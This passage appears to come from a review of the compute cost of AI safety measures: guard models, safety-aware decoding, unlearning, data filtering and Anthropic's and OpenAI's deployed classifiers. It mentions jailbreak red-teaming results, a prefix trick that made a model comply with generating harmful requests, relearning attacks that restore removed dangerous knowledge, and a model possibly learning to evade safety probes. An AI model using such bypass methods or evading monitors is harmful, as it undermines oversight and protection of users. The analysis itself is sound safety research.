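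These large factors apply only to Bython. For C++, XGrammar2 alone took 1.5 to 2.1 times as long as unconstrained decoding with one request at a time, and for JSON it added only 5–19% to the time. Preparing CFGZIP for a JSON schema took longer than the time it saved on one request, so it is worth using only for schemas that are used repeatedly.

### Text written out of order

Diffusion language models begin with a row of blanks and fill them in any order, so a constrained decoding engine has to check whether the remaining blanks can still be filled to give a valid result. In *Constrained Decoding of Diffusion LLMs with Context-Free Grammars*, Mündler, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025) built an engine that rejects any token that would make a valid result impossible and has the model propose another.

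The engine increased the time per answer by an average of 30% across four diffusion models. The results ranged from 190% slower for DreamCoder on C++ to 19% faster for LLaDA on the same tasks. LLaDA ran faster because the engine often cut its generation short. After 100 rejected tokens, the engine stops the model and inserts a random valid completion. This seems to lose few working answers, since in preliminary tests only 0.7% of answers that needed more than 50 new attempts worked. LLaDA's share of working programs rose from 3.8% to 5.3%. Stopping a coding agent that is likely to fail saves compute in much the same way.

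Mündler and colleagues also report a median overhead of 125% for ordinary code models that fill gaps in existing programs. The overhead was 320% for a model with 1.3 billion parameters and 20% for one with 33 billion. The check added a few milliseconds per token for both, which is a small share of the time a large model takes to generate each token. Percentages measured on small research models may therefore overstate the overhead on the largest ones.

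### Rules about what a program does

Some engines check more than grammar. *ChopChop* (Nagy, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rule that a sum may contain only odd numbers. After `1+2`, the engine forbids another plus sign, because 2 is even. It still allows another digit, because the number could become 21.

ChopChop enforced two practical rules. One requires a rewritten program to be equivalent to the original, and the other requires TypeScript code to use its data types correctly. CodeLlama-13B took about 81 milliseconds per token on the test hardware, and the checks added between 49 and 173 milliseconds per token.

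In one version of the rewriting task, the model never succeeded without the constraint and succeeded in 42 of 50 attempts with it. Retrying without the constraint, however many times, would probably not have matched that. In another version, where the prompt asked the model to mark off its code clearly, the constraint raised successes from 13 to 38. Although time per token roughly doubled, each success took about a third less time, assuming answers of similar length.

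On the TypeScript tasks, the model's code compiled in 259 of 360 attempts without ChopChop and 319 with it. On the same assumption, each success took 24% to 130% longer with ChopChop, depending on how much randomness the experimenters allowed. Across the three models tested, 96.4% of the tokens that the TypeScript checker accepted were the model's first choice, so most of the checking changed nothing. A constraint can also leave a model stuck. If the model has declared a value constant and then generates code that changes it, the engine blocks the change but can't undo the declaration. The model may then fill the remaining space with comments or needless arithmetic, which uses more compute for no benefit.

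### Savings from fewer failures

Sullivan and Koller's results allow a rough estimate of what constraints save by preventing failed outputs. Dividing their average time per answer by the share of answers that did what the user asked gives the seconds spent per correct answer. The figures here are for one request at a time, with no constraint, with XGrammar2 and with CFGZIP.

| Model | JSON | C++ | Bython |
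|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 24.6 → 4.8 | 4.7 → 4.5 | 60 → 19 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2.0 → 2.0 | 3.5 → 3.5 | 234 → 14 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 2.1 → 2.1 | 5.7 → 6.0 | 25 → 7.5 |

The constraint saves a great deal when the model doesn't know the format well, which here means Bython for every model and JSON for the weakest one. It saves almost nothing when the model already writes the format correctly. The engine matters too. With XGrammar2 alone, Llama would have needed 136 seconds per correct Bython program and gpt-oss 42, both worse than with no constraint. In batches of eight, even the faster engine raised the time per correct C++ program by 15–36%. (These figures leave out preparation time. They equal the cost of retrying only if every attempt has the same chance of success, and some problems may be beyond a model however often it tries.)

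In Verma's tests of tool calls, 84.5% of Qwen3-8B's unconstrained calls were valid JSON. A program that repeated each failed call until it got a valid one would need $1/0.845 = 1.18$ calls on average. Enforcing the schema made every call valid but slowed the model by a factor of 1.19 to 1.27 in his speed tests. If the slowdown was similar for tool calls, retrying and constraining would take about the same time. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B produced valid JSON every time without a constraint, so adding one would save no retries.

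A valid call can still be wrong. The schema raised the share of Qwen's calls that were valid by 15.5 percentage points, but the share that named the right function with the right arguments rose only 5.5 points, from 52.0% to 57.5%. That share didn't change for the other two models.

Constraints can also make answers worse. Verma gave three models school mathematics problems and compared asking for JSON in the prompt with enforcing it. Enforcement reduced Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 95.1% to 93.9%, gpt-oss-20b's from 79.5% to 75.1%, and Llama-3.1-8B's from 80.5% to 55.2%. Llama had the smallest slowdown in the speed tests, but with its extra mistakes included, each correct answer would take about 55% more time. Geng and colleagues found instead that constraints improved results by up to 4%, even on similar mathematics problems. The two studies may disagree because they used different engines,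 prompts and schemas.

An operator whose model usually gets the format right can ask for JSON in the prompt, check each answer and rerun only the requests that fail. This is a fairer baseline for a claimed compute saving than a system that accepts whatever the model writes.

### How speculative decoding works

In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all in one run, instead of running once for each token. The system keeps the drafted tokens before the first one the large model rejects, and replaces that one with a token from the large model. In the standard version, a randomized acceptance rule gives each possible text the same probability as if the large model had generated it alone.

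The gain depends on how often the large model accepts the drafts. Suppose the small model drafts $T$ tokens per round, each has a chance $a$ of acceptance, and one run of the small model takes a fraction $c$ of the time that the large one takes. If checking a draft takes as long as writing one token, then

$$\text{speedup} = \frac{1 + a + a^2 + \dots + a^T}{1 + cT}.$$

The numerator is the average number of tokens each round produces, including the one the large model always supplies. The denominator is the time the round takes, measured in large-model runs. With a 1.1-billion-parameter drafter and a 13-billion-parameter main model, $c$ is about 0.085. If $T = 4$ and $a = 0.8$, each round produces 3.36 tokens in the time of 1.34 large-model runs, so the system generates text 2.5 times as fast as the large model alone. At $a = 0.2$, it is 7% slower.

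Speculative decoding increases arithmetic even when it saves time. In the faster case, the large model processes five tokens per round and the small one processes four, to produce 3.36 tokens. This takes about 59% more arithmetic per token than the large model would need by itself. The extra work adds little time on a chip that would otherwise be waiting for memory, but on a fully loaded chip it takes capacity away from other requests. A speedup measured on one conversation may therefore shrink or disappear on a busy server.

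### Does the safety part make it faster?

Wang, Zhu and Cheng (2025), in *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding*, use the drafter to make the large model safer. They start with a small model that somebody has trained to stop a harmful answer even after it has begun. In one pairing, a fine-tuned TinyLlama with 1.1 billion parameters drafts for Llama 2 with 13 billion. The system combines the two models' probabilities for each possible next token $x$:

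$$F(x) = P_{\text{large}}(x) + \alpha\,\big(P_{\text{small}}(x) - P_{\text{large}}(x)\big).$$

A larger $\alpha$ gives the small model more influence. With a single method of combining the models, Wang and colleagues found that a large $\alpha$ severely damaged performance on mathematics problems, while a small one did too little for safety. They therefore switch between two methods according to how often the combined system accepts the drafts. On harmless requests, the two models' predictions tend to agree, and the system mostly chooses from tokens that both rank highly, falling back on the large model when its top-ranked tokens are missing. On harmful requests, the safer small model's predictions tend to differ from the large model's. When agreement drops, the system can also choose tokens that only the small model ranks highly, which makes a refusal possible.

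Wang and colleagues report that the method speeds up inference and credit this to the speculative sampling. The formulas support this, but mixing some of the small model into the target also adds to the speedup. In the standard version, the chance that the large model accepts a token is the overlap between the two models' probabilities, and mixing increases this overlap. It multiplies the rejection rate by $1 - \alpha$, for $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 and ignoring the restrictions on which tokens the system considers. If the large model alone would reject 40% of drafts, then $\alpha = 0.5$ cuts this to 20%. In the example above, the speedup would rise from 1.7 to 2.5.

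So the safety component can add some speed of its own, but only because it makes the output more like that of a smaller, less capable model. A drafter with no safety training would give the same gain if its predictions overlapped equally well with the large model's. When the defence is most needed, the two models disagree and the system rejects more drafts, so each token takes longer. A harmful request might still finish sooner, because a refusal is short.

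A fair test would compare three systems: the large model alone, the large model with an ordinary drafter, and the full safety method. The difference between the first two is the effect of drafting, and the difference between the last two is the effect of the safety component. Suppose ordinary drafting makes a model 2.5 times as fast and a safe variant keeps 99.8% of that speedup. The safe variant is then 2.495 times as fast as the large model alone, but 0.2% slower than the system without the safety component. A developer could truthfully advertise either figure, but only the second measures the safety component's effect on speed.

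Wang and colleagues' method may still save compute for an operator who has already decided to defend the model during decoding. Similar defences generally fine-tune a second model about as large as the first and run the large model at least once per token. A 1.1-billion-parameter drafter takes much less compute to train and run, though it takes up chip memory and must use the same vocabulary as the main model.

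## Distillation and safety training

Distillation uses a large model to train a small one, which the operator then runs alone, whereas in speculative decoding the large model still checks everything the small one drafts. Developers use distillation to make guard models that need less compute to run, and some have tried using it to remove dangerous abilities from the main model. Whether it saves compute depends on what the developer would otherwise have run or trained.

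### How a large guard teaches a small one

Lee, Seong and colleagues (2024), in *HarmAug*, trained a guard with 435 million parameters to imitate Llama Guard 3, a guard model from Meta with 8 billion. Each training example is a request, an answer to it, and a label $c$ that marks the pair as harmful or harmless. The teacher gives a probability $p$ that the pair is harmful, the student gives its own probability $q$, and training adjusts the student to reduce

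$$(1-\lambda)\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) + \lambda\, L(q, c).$$

The first term measures how far the student's prediction is from the teacher's, and the second measures how far it is from the label. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the two terms count equally. The student did best when the teacher's probabilities were rounded to yes or no.

The existing dataset contains too few kinds of harmful request, and a small student model trained on it misses other kinds, so Lee and colleagues used a 2-billion-parameter language model to generate 100,000 more requests. The model complied only 13% of the time at first, but 97% of the time when they began its reply with an agreeable phrase. Other models wrote a refusal and a harmful answer to each request, and Llama Guard 3 labelled the results.

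The student's F1 score averaged 0.736 over four benchmarks, against 0.708 for its teacher. A student can outscore its teacher because it also learns from the dataset's labels. The invented requests explain only part of the result, since a student trained without them scored 0.727. The table compares the cost of running the two guards on one of the benchmarks, using a rented A100 chip.

| Measure | Llama Guard 3 | Student | Student's share |
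|---|---|---|---|
| Operations per token | 124 billion | 0.74 billion | 0.6% |
| Time per token | 172.6 µs | 43.2 µs | 25% |
| Peak memory | 28.8 GB | 3.4 GB | 12% |
| Rental cost of the whole test | $0.083 | $0.022 | 26% |

The student uses 167 times fewer operations than Llama Guard 3, but its rental cost is lower by a factor of less than 4. The operation count for Llama Guard 3 also looks too high. At 2 operations per parameter, an 8-billion-parameter model needs about 16 billion operations per token, which would be roughly 20 times the student's count. The published count may include the long fixed instructions that Llama Guard reads with every conversation. The rental cost is probably the best guide to what an operator would save.

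This comparison shows no saving for an operator who had no guard before. Placed in front of a 27-billion-parameter chatbot, the student would increase computation by up to 1.4%. If it filtered prompts, it would have to block about that share of average-sized requests to save as much compute as it used, and the production refusal rate used earlier was 0.05%.

Developers also run guards during testing, where using a smaller guard saves compute directly. Lee and colleagues trained a model to write prompts that draw harmful answers, with a guard scoring every attempt. Training took 17 hours and 23 minutes with Llama Guard 3 and 9 hours and 8 minutes with the student. When Llama Guard 3 judged the finished prompts, those from the student's run scored 0.82 out of 1, compared with 0.99 for those from the Llama Guard 3 run. Training with HateBERT, an older and smaller classifier, took only 8 hours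 and 32 minutes, but the resulting prompts scored zero, so the compute was wasted.

### Guards for ordinary processors

Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026), in *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, distilled the same teacher, Llama Guard 3, into guards that run without a graphics chip. The teacher labelled about 97,000 prompts in 7.9 hours. The students ranged from a simple word-counting model to a language model with half a billion parameters. The test set had 5,761 harmful prompts and 600 harmless ones, with extra weight on harmless prompts that look harmful.

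| Guard | Parameters | Time per prompt | Harmful prompts blocked | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 8 billion | Not timed | 73.6% | 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5 student | 0.5 billion | 128 ms | 70.8% | 3.8% |
| DistilBERT student | 66 million | 24 ms | 77.1% | 10.3% |

The abstract gives the 3.8% and the 24 milliseconds in the same sentence, but they come from different students. The 128 milliseconds comes from a compressed version of the Qwen student, which was somewhat worse at naming the type of harm than the full version that produced the 3.8%. The difference between 3.8% and 4.8% is only six prompts out of 600, which could easily be chance.

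The faster student, DistilBERT, may not save time overall. It takes 103 milliseconds less per prompt but raises false alarms on 6.5 percentage points more of the harmless prompts. If traffic resembled this harmless set, 1.6 seconds of repeated work per extra false alarm would cancel the time saved. Ordinary traffic has fewer tricky prompts, so the real threshold would be higher.

Cruz Filho and colleagues didn't time the teacher on the same processor, so they have no measured saving, but they cite earlier work in which guards of the teacher's size took seconds per request. The compute used for labelling is easier to judge, because labelling 97,000 prompts takes 97,000 runs of the teacher. An operator who would otherwise have run the teacher on every prompt recovers that compute after roughly 97,000 prompts, plus however many more it takes to offset the compute used to train and run the student.

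### Sending only the hard cases to the large guard

An operator can also keep both guards and use the large one sparingly. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *SafeRoute*, trained a small network, the router, to pick out the cases where a 1-billion-parameter guard is wrong and an 8-billion-parameter guard is right. The router reads the internal state that the small guard has already computed, so it adds little work. (Some deployed systems arrange their classifiers in a similar cascade.)

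On one benchmark, only 5.3% of the examples were cases of this kind. A perfect router would have reached an F1 score of 0.815 there, compared with 0.670 for the small guard and 0.709 for the large one. The real router was less selective, sending 19.7% of examples to the large guard across six benchmarks. Its F1 score averaged 0.755, compared with 0.672 for the small guard and 0.750 for the large one.

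If the small guard takes a fraction $c$ of the large guard's time and the router escalates a share $e$ of the cases, the pair takes about $c + e$ times as long as the large guard alone, so it saves time when $e < 1 - c$. On ToxicChat, a set of 5,083 mostly harmless user prompts, the small guard took 33 seconds in total, the large one 149 and the routed pair 75. Here $c$ is 0.22, so routing would save time even if the router escalated three-quarters of the prompts.

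The routed pair takes half as long as the large guard but 2.3 times as long as the small one. The extra time may still be worthwhile because the routed pair raises fewer false alarms. The published precision and recall imply that the small guard raised false alarms on about 15% of the harmless ToxicChat prompts and the routed pair on about 5%. The routed pair therefore avoided about 475 false alarms in 43 extra seconds, or 90 milliseconds per false alarm avoided. If a false alarm makes the user ask again, the repeated request could easily take more chip time than that.

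These figures come from a corrected version of the paper. In the original experiments, a formatting error often gave the small guard the word "None" instead of the user's prompt while the team was preparing the router's training data. About 70% of the training examples were of the affected type. A second error duplicated the token that marks the start of the text. The team fixed both errors, retrained every router and repeated all the tests. The main conclusions held, although the small guard's average F1 score fell from 0.680 to 0.672. The corrected version still has a weakness, because paraphrases of the same example can appear in both the training and the validation data, though not in the six test sets.

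### One guard, three latencies

Some guards write out their reasoning before they give a verdict. *GuardReasoner* taught models to do this with 127,000 examples, for which GPT-4o had written the reasoning. Its 8-billion-parameter version had an average F1 score of 84.1%, against 67.5% for the same model trained on the same data without the reasoning. (A version trained on only one of the datasets, also without reasoning, scored 78.9%.)

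GuardReasoner takes 35.77 milliseconds per query in its own paper, 792 in *REALGUARD* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), and 4,407.8 in *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* (Sai, Wen and Chen, 2026). Neither model size nor output length explains the gap, since all three papers tested the 8-billion-parameter version and its output was 260 to 290 tokens each time. Sai and colleagues left out the second stage of GuardReasoner's training, but that doesn't change the computation per token.

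Batching probably explains the average of 35.77 milliseconds per query. The model's parameters take up about 16 gigabytes, and an H100 chip needs about 5 milliseconds to read them from memory. Writing 260 tokens for a single query, with one read per token, would therefore take at least 1.2 seconds. The lower average is possible only if the chip handles many queries at once, so it must be the total running time divided by the number of queries, which measures throughput rather than latency.

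For each paper, the table compares GuardReasoner with a guard that writes only its verdict. The last column gives the extra time per extra token.

| Measured by | Set-up | GuardReasoner | Verdict only | Ratio | Time per extra token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *GuardReasoner* | One H100, software that batches queries | 35.77 ms | 13.87 ms | 2.6 | 0.09 ms |
| Liu and colleagues | Batches of 8 | 792 ms | 67.70 ms | 12 | 2.7 ms |
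| Sai and colleagues | One H100 | 4,407.8 ms | 110.56 ms | 40 | 15 ms |

An 8-billion-parameter model takes about 15 milliseconds per token when it serves one request at a time, as in the JSON tests described earlier. The verdict-only guards also differ. The first two are versions of the same model trained without reasoning, and they write about 15 tokens, while Sai and colleagues used Llama Guard 3, which writes about 4. Still, written reasoning slows a guard by a factor of 2.6 on a heavily loaded chip and up to 40 on a lightly loaded one, so anyone proposing a replacement for it can report a much larger speedup by testing with small batches.

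### Reasoning without writing it down

Both later papers propose such a replacement, using guards that reason in latent form. The model feeds its last internal state back in as the next input instead of turning it into a word. Training starts with written reasoning and replaces it with these internal steps in stages. The guard by Sai and colleagues always takes six steps. RealGuard, by Liu and colleagues, stops when it predicts that it needs no more steps, and its 8-billion-parameter version takes 1.6 on average.

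RealGuard is 12.6 to 15.7 times faster than GuardReasoner, depending on the size of the model. At 8 billion parameters, it takes 56.83 milliseconds, and its mean F1 score is about one point higher than GuardReasoner's. Llama Guard 3 takes only 29.00 milliseconds in the same test, so switching from it to RealGuard would roughly double the time spent on guarding but raise the F1 score for harmful requests from 68.8% to 82.8%.

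RealGuard is probably slower than Llama Guard because its output is longer, not because it reasons. It generates about 12 more tokens because it reports three verdicts in a structured format, and at 2.7 milliseconds each, those tokens account for the whole difference. Liu and colleagues also trained a version that gives the same three verdicts without reasoning. It took 67.70 milliseconds, slightly longer than RealGuard, and its mean F1 score was two points lower. Latent reasoning therefore appears to add almost no time in this set-up, and a shorter output format might remove much of the remaining gap.

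Sai and colleagues found similar results. Their guard is 12.9 times faster than GuardReasoner and 3.1 times slower than Llama Guard 3, and it scores 8.2 points higher than Llama Guard. When they switched off all six internal steps in the finished guard, it kept about two-thirds of that advantage, so most of the improvement came from the training, which adds no compute to a query.

Latent reasoning produces no written explanation, but RealGuard has a separate 1-billion-parameter model that can generate one on request in 245 milliseconds. Explaining every decision would bring the total to 302 milliseconds each, still well below GuardReasoner's 792. The explanations are less dependable, though. An automatic judge accepted 88% of them, and in one published example the explanation supports a wrong verdict.

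Training the 8-billion-parameter RealGuard took 120 GPU-hours, on top of the training of GuardReasoner, from which it starts. With batches of 8, it saves 735 milliseconds per query and recovers those hours after about 590,000 queries. On a busy chip, where dropping the written reasoning saves only about 22 milliseconds, it would need about 20 million. (This treats all the chips as equal and leaves out the compute for shortening the training explanations and tuning the settings.)

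### InstructGPT: safety or usefulness?

Safety training can also change the main model. The best-known example of a saving is InstructGPT, which OpenAI described in the 2022 paper *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. Human raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The smaller model does about 1/135 as much arithmetic per token.

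The training also took little compute. OpenAI used 4.9 petaflop/s-days to train the largest InstructGPT model, also with 175 billion parameters, to imitate answers written by people, and 60 for reinforcement learning. (A petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at $10^{15}$ operations per second.) Training GPT-3 had taken 3,640 petaflop/s-days, so the additional training came to 1.8% of that. Leike's estimate of 5–20%, quoted earlier, is for the whole development effort, which presumably includes staff time and human feedback.

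The case is weaker as evidence that safety saves compute. GPT-3 had learned only to continue text, and it often failed to do what the user asked. InstructGPT's training mostly corrected this, and OpenAI told the people who rated answers during training to prioritize helpfulness to the user. The safety results were mixed. InstructGPT's text was less toxic than GPT-3's when the prompt asked for respectful language, but not when the prompt made no such request, and it was more toxic when the prompt asked for toxic text.

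A company with no interest in safety would have wanted most of this training anyway, and instruction training has since become standard. The right baseline today is a model that follows instructions but hasn't been trained to refuse harmful ones. The InstructGPT comparison doesn't include such a model, so it can't show whether the safety part of the training saved compute. As with any gain in capability, the operator also saves compute only by switching to the smaller model. Raters may prefer that model's answers on everyday requests, but it can't do everything the larger one can.

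### Removing a capability by distillation

Refusal training leaves dangerous knowledge in the model, where an attacker may still reach it. Unlearning is meant to remove that knowledge by training a finished model to perform badly on one subject and normally on everything else. But anyone who has the model's parameters can usually restore the lost ability with a little more training. Researchers call this a relearning attack.

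Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, found a way to make the removal last. They trained a 100-million-parameter model on equal amounts of English and Korean text, and treated Korean as the dangerous ability. They trained a second model of the same size only on the English. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only one until the two gave almost identical outputs. In a relearning attack, the bilingual model still recovered its Korean much faster than the English-only model learned it. A blank model trained to imitate the English-only model was about as resistant to relearning as the English-only model itself. Traces of the old ability evidently survive in the old parameters, even when they no longer show in the model's behaviour.

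A developer doesn't normally have a clean model to imitate, so the practical method first suppresses the ability with ordinary unlearning and then distils the result into a blank model. Distillation made the model more resistant to relearning with all three unlearning methods that Lee, Foote and colleagues tried. How resistant it becomes also depends on the quality of the suppressed model. In a second experiment, where multiplication and division were the skills to be removed, one unlearning method cut accuracy on addition and subtraction to 62%, while the best one kept it at 80%. The model distilled from the one with 62% accuracy was less resistant to relearning.

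Training a student model from scratch takes about 6 operations per parameter for each token, and running the teacher to produce the outputs takes another 2 per teacher parameter. If the two models are the same size, each token takes a third more computation than in ordinary training, though training the student may take fewer tokens.

To reduce the cost, the team also tried damaging the suppressed model only partly and then repairing it by distillation. They call this method UNDO. If $\theta$ stands for the suppressed model's parameters and $N$ for random noise, the damaged model is

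$$\theta_{\text{damaged}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta + \alpha\beta N.$$

The model is unchanged at $\alpha = 0$ and blank at $\alpha = \beta = 1$. More damage makes the removal more robust, but the repair takes longer. At its strongest setting, UNDO was as resistant as a model retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, and used 60–80% of the compute that retraining took. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data.

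The 20–40% saving is relative to retraining. For a developer who would otherwise have released the model unchanged or relied on refusals, the remaining 60–80% is extra compute. The experiments used very small models and mostly artificial skills. UNDO also made unlearning more robust on a benchmark of knowledge related to weapons of mass destruction, but it is unclear whether the same percentages would apply to a model thousands of times larger.

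### Filtering the training data instead

A developer who knows in advance which knowledge to leave out can remove it from the training data. Lee, Foote and colleagues consider precise filtering impractical at the necessary scale, because somebody has to label all the data. Approximate filtering, however, takes little compute. Per parameter, processing a token takes a third as many operations as training on it. A 300-million-parameter classifier that processed all the training text of a 7-billion-parameter model would add 1.4% to the training compute. If the developer first used a list of suspicious words to select a tenth of the documents, the classifier would add 0.14%.

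*Deep Ignorance*, a 2025 paper by Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues, tested filtering dangerous text out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. The filter, which combined a word list with a classifier, added less than 1% to the training compute. Models trained on the filtered data resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. The models could still use dangerous information that appeared in the prompt, such as web search results, so an operator might also need other safeguards.

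The table shows the total training compute under each approach, with the original training as 100 units. The totals are based on the assumption that the filter removes little text, so retraining takes as much compute as the original training.

| Approach | Total compute |
|---|---|
| Train without protection | 100 |
| Filter the data, then train | About 101 |
| Train, then suppress the ability (easily reversed) | Slightly over 100 |
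| Train, suppress, then apply UNDO | 160–180 |
| Train, then retrain on filtered data | About 200 |

So UNDO is a poor substitute for a filter that the developer could have applied at the start. It makes more sense when the developer discovers a danger only after training, or wants to keep the full model for vetted users and release a restricted version to everyone else.

If a filter removed 5% of the training text and the developer didn't replace it, training would take 5% less compute. That reduction wouldn't be evidence that filtering saves compute, because dropping any 5% of the text would have the same effect.

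### When the distillation was planned anyway

Many developers already distil their large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run. If they suppress a dangerous ability in the large model first, the only extra compute is for the suppression. Suppose a developer has trained a 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens and plans to distil it into an 8-billion-parameter model, using 1 trillion tokens. The distillation takes about $1.9 \times 10^{23}$ operations. One pass of unlearning over 0.01% of the original data, or 1.5 billion tokens, takes about $6 \times 10^{20}$ operations, which adds 0.3%, and ten passes would add about 3%.

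The small model takes much less compute to run than the large one, but the developer would have had this saving from the distillation even without the unlearning. The unlearning therefore improves safety with almost no extra compute, but it doesn't reduce the compute used.

The compute needed for safety also depends on how the developer makes the small model. The experiments that showed strong resistance to relearning started from a blank model. Developers can save compute by starting from a smaller trained model or a cut-down copy of the large one, but such a model may carry the dangerous ability in its own parameters, as the bilingual model did even after it had learned to imitate the English-only one. The developer would then have to start from a blank model or damage the existing one first, and the extra training would count as compute spent on safety. The developer would also have to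 protect both versions of the large model, since the original still has the ability and the suppressed version could quickly relearn it.

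## What deployed safeguards cost

Most of the figures so far come from experiments, but Anthropic and OpenAI have also published a few for safeguards they run on their own models. All of these safeguards add compute. Anthropic has reduced the overhead of one system from about 24% to about 1%. OpenAI's newest monitoring adds about a fifth to the compute of the work it covers.

### Anthropic's first classifiers

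Constitutional Classifiers are guard models that mainly screen conversations for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic writes a "constitution", a list of what is and isn't allowed, has Claude generate example conversations from it, and trains the classifiers on those examples.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports tests of a prototype safeguard in which 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that would make the model answer all ten forbidden questions. Nobody found one, but the prototype refused too many harmless requests and used too much compute to be practical.

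The updated version used 23.7% more compute than the unguarded model and reduced the success rate of 10,000 machine-written attacks from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals on real traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points (19 of the 5,000 conversations sampled), which was not statistically significant. Human testers had spent their 3,000 hours on the prototype, so at first only automated tests supported the updated version, which used less compute than the prototype. Anthropic then opened the updated version to the public for a week, and one participant found a universal jailbreak.

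### How Anthropic reduced the overhead

The previous generation of this system had one classifier for the user's prompt and a smaller one for the model's answer. Cunningham and colleagues replaced both with an exchange classifier, which reads the prompt and then the answer as the model writes it. It can therefore recognise a harmful answer that would look innocent out of context. The server caches the earlier text so that the classifier doesn't reprocess it for each new batch of tokens. But the new classifier was built on Claude Haiku 3.5, a larger model than the old answer classifier, and the safeguard's compute rose by 50%.

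They reduced the added compute again with a two-stage cascade. A small classifier reads every exchange, and a larger one reads only those that the small one flags. A flag from the small classifier leads to a second check rather than a refusal, so many false alarms are acceptable at the first stage.

The small classifier used about a third as much compute as the large one and escalated about 10% of exchanges to it. The cascade therefore used $0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43$ times as much compute as running the large classifier on every exchange, and the small classifier accounted for 77% of that.

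The last step was to replace the small classifier with a linear probe, which adds almost no compute. The probe escalates 5.5% of traffic to the large classifier, so the safeguard uses about 5.5% of the compute needed to run the large classifier on everything, or about an eighth of what the earlier cascade used. Cunningham and colleagues report the same eightfold reduction.

A simple probe would produce too many false alarms, since one odd token could get a whole answer flagged. Cunningham and colleagues average the probe's scores over 16 tokens during training and use a similar running average after training. During training, they also give the most weight to the tokens with the highest harm scores. Otherwise the probe would learn to flag the harmless opening of a harmful answer. On about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to break the safeguards, the probe did almost as well as a classifier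 built on Claude Haiku 4.5, though it flagged more harmless scientific requests.

The probe and the classifier also tend to make different mistakes, so the final system combines their scores for escalated exchanges, weighting the probe at 55% and the classifier at 45%.

The table compares the four systems. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got a system to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

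| System | Relative compute | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100 | 13 | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

### Which baseline gives 40-fold

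Cunningham and colleagues report in their abstract a 40-fold reduction in compute relative to the exchange classifier, which uses the most compute of the four systems ($150/3.5 = 43$). Compared with the previous generation, the reduction is about 29-fold.

Part of the reduction came from switching to a newer model and improving the software, not from the new design. Those changes alone cut the large classifier's compute to a third, which would have brought the exchange classifier from 150 to 50. The cascade then reduced that figure to 27.8 and the probe reduced it to 3.5, so the two design changes together account for a factor of about 14.

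None of these factors is a saving compared with having no safeguard. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the final system's overhead at roughly 1% if applied to the traffic of Claude Opus 4.0. This fits the other figures, since 3.5% of the original 23.7% is 0.8%. For a company that must run such classifiers, switching to the final system would reduce total compute from 123.7 units to about 101, or by 18%, while a company that had no classifiers would use about 1% more compute by adding it.

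The size of the drop in refusals also depends on the baseline. Anthropic reports an 87% drop, from the 0.38% in the 2025 announcement to 0.05%. But the previous-generation system in the table refused only 0.073% of production traffic, and the drop from that rate is 32%. The final system refuses slightly more traffic than either of the two intermediate systems.

The evidence on robustness is encouraging but limited. Testers made about 198,000 attempts on the final system over an estimated 1,736 hours and found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. Even at the previous generation's rate of 0.01871 high-risk vulnerabilities per thousand attempts, they would have had about a 12% chance of finding at most one. The testing rounds are also hard to compare because the systems guarded different Claude models, and Anthropic changed the rewards and replaced four of the eight questions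 before the last two rounds. The compute reduction doesn't seem to have made the safeguard much weaker, but it's harder to tell whether the final system stops attacks better than the cascade.

### A month of real traffic

Cunningham and colleagues ran the final system on Claude Sonnet 4.5's production traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. They call this a shadow deployment, which normally means that a system scores real requests without acting on the results. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the complete system flagged 0.05%, so the second stage cleared about 109 of every 110 exchanges it received.

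Nearly all of this safeguard's compute goes to checking acceptable exchanges, so stopping answers can offset little of it. Even if the flagged exchanges were ten times as long as average and the system stopped them at the first token, it would save only 0.5% of compute, about half of what the safeguard adds.

Anthropic describes the 0.05% figure as the refusal rate on harmless queries, but Cunningham and colleagues define it as the share of all queries refused. Some of the flagged queries may have been real attacks, so the rate of false refusals could be lower than 0.05%. A shadow deployment also can't show how many users would have reworded a refused request and tried again.

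The 1% figure excludes the cost of building the system. Anthropic had to generate the training conversations, fine-tune several classifiers, and pay testers up to $35,000 each for successful attacks. A company with Anthropic's traffic can spread these costs over a huge number of requests. Some of the work has to be repeated for each new main model.

Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini, discussed earlier in connection with false alarms, are similar. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a review of that January's research, concludes from the two companies' papers that probes are now a practical, deployed part of safety systems for the most advanced models. The review also notes that both systems are designed to detect misuse by people. Neither addresses a model that learns during training to avoid setting off the probe.

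### OpenAI's safety reasoning

OpenAI uses a more compute-intensive guard, Safety Reasoner, for some of its products. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes it as an internal model that reads a written safety policy together with the content and reasons about whether the content breaks the policy. In some recent launches, this reasoning used as much as 16% of total compute.

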